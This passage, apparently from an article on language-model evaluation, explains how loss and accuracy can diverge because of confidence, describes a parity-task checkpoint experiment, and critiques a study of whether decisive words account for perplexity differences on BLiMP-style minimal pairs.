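The least accurate model has the lowest perplexity, and the most accurate one has the highest loss. To find where two models tie, one sets their losses equal and solves for accuracy. A new model with confidence c′ has the same loss L as the old one if its accuracy is

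a′ = (L + log(1 − c′)) / (log(1 − c′) − log c′)

A model with a confidence of 0.8 needs an accuracy of only 76.3% to match the cautious model's loss. A model with a confidence of 0.999 needs 92.03%. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%, because a single confident mistake adds so much to the loss.

This isn't a flaw if the aim is to measure probabilities, because for a given accuracy, the formula gives the lowest loss when confidence equals accuracy. But it means that models with equal loss can differ in accuracy, and that some of the fall in loss during training may come from better-calibrated confidence rather than more accurate predictions. The formula assumes that every prediction has the same confidence, which is not true of real models.

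To see how often such wrong rankings occur in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the same lengths as in training, log perplexity and the test score correlated at −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably meant better predictions. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

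Transformers generalize poorly to longer strings on this task, so even the best checkpoint may have been weak, and some of the differences between checkpoints may be noise. Still, the result suggests that loss is a better guide to ability when a test resembles the training text. Comparisons of models with equal loss usually measure that loss on text like the training data, while benchmark prompts may be quite different.

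### Whether the right words cause the difference

A model may choose the right option by likelihood for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* using pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words. For example, the last word should account for the difference in perplexity between "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself".

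They placed the sentences in prompts that described them correctly or incorrectly, and counted a model as right if the correct prompt had the lower perplexity. They then calculated what share of the difference came from the decisive words, adding up the absolute differences in perplexity token by token. The study covered four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and five tasks:

- Two grammar tests from BLiMP, with 1,000 pairs each, on reflexive pronouns and on verbs that need a living subject or agent.
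- 2,097 pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences.
- 1,286 pairs about social stereotypes.
- 250 lists of nonsense words, some with one real word, as a check on the method.

In the nonsense lists, the real word caused most of the difference, as it should. On the other tasks, the decisive words consistently had more influence than other words but usually did not explain the whole difference. They mattered most for ambiguity, where they sometimes explained the whole difference. On the grammar and stereotype tests, they explained at most about half. Accuracy did not correlate with the share of the difference that the decisive words explained, so a model could do well on a test even when much of the difference came from other words.

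The models may rely on cues other than the expected ones, as Prins and colleagues conclude, but a share below 100% doesn't prove it. A word can change what a reader should expect next, so a model that has understood it should also change its predictions for later words. Using absolute values also makes noise add up. If the decisive word changes by 4 units and 20 other tokens each change by 0.2 in random directions, the decisive word accounts for only half of the total, even though the other changes nearly cancel out. Prins and colleagues' second measure, which compares the decisive words with a typical token and takes direction into account, gave more mixed results across tasks.

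The same check would be useful for learning curves on tests such as BLiMP. If accuracy rises between two checkpoints, researchers could see whether the decisive words account for a growing share of the difference. The final full stop contributed to the difference in several of these tests, and a rise that came mainly from it would be weak evidence that the model had learned the grammar.
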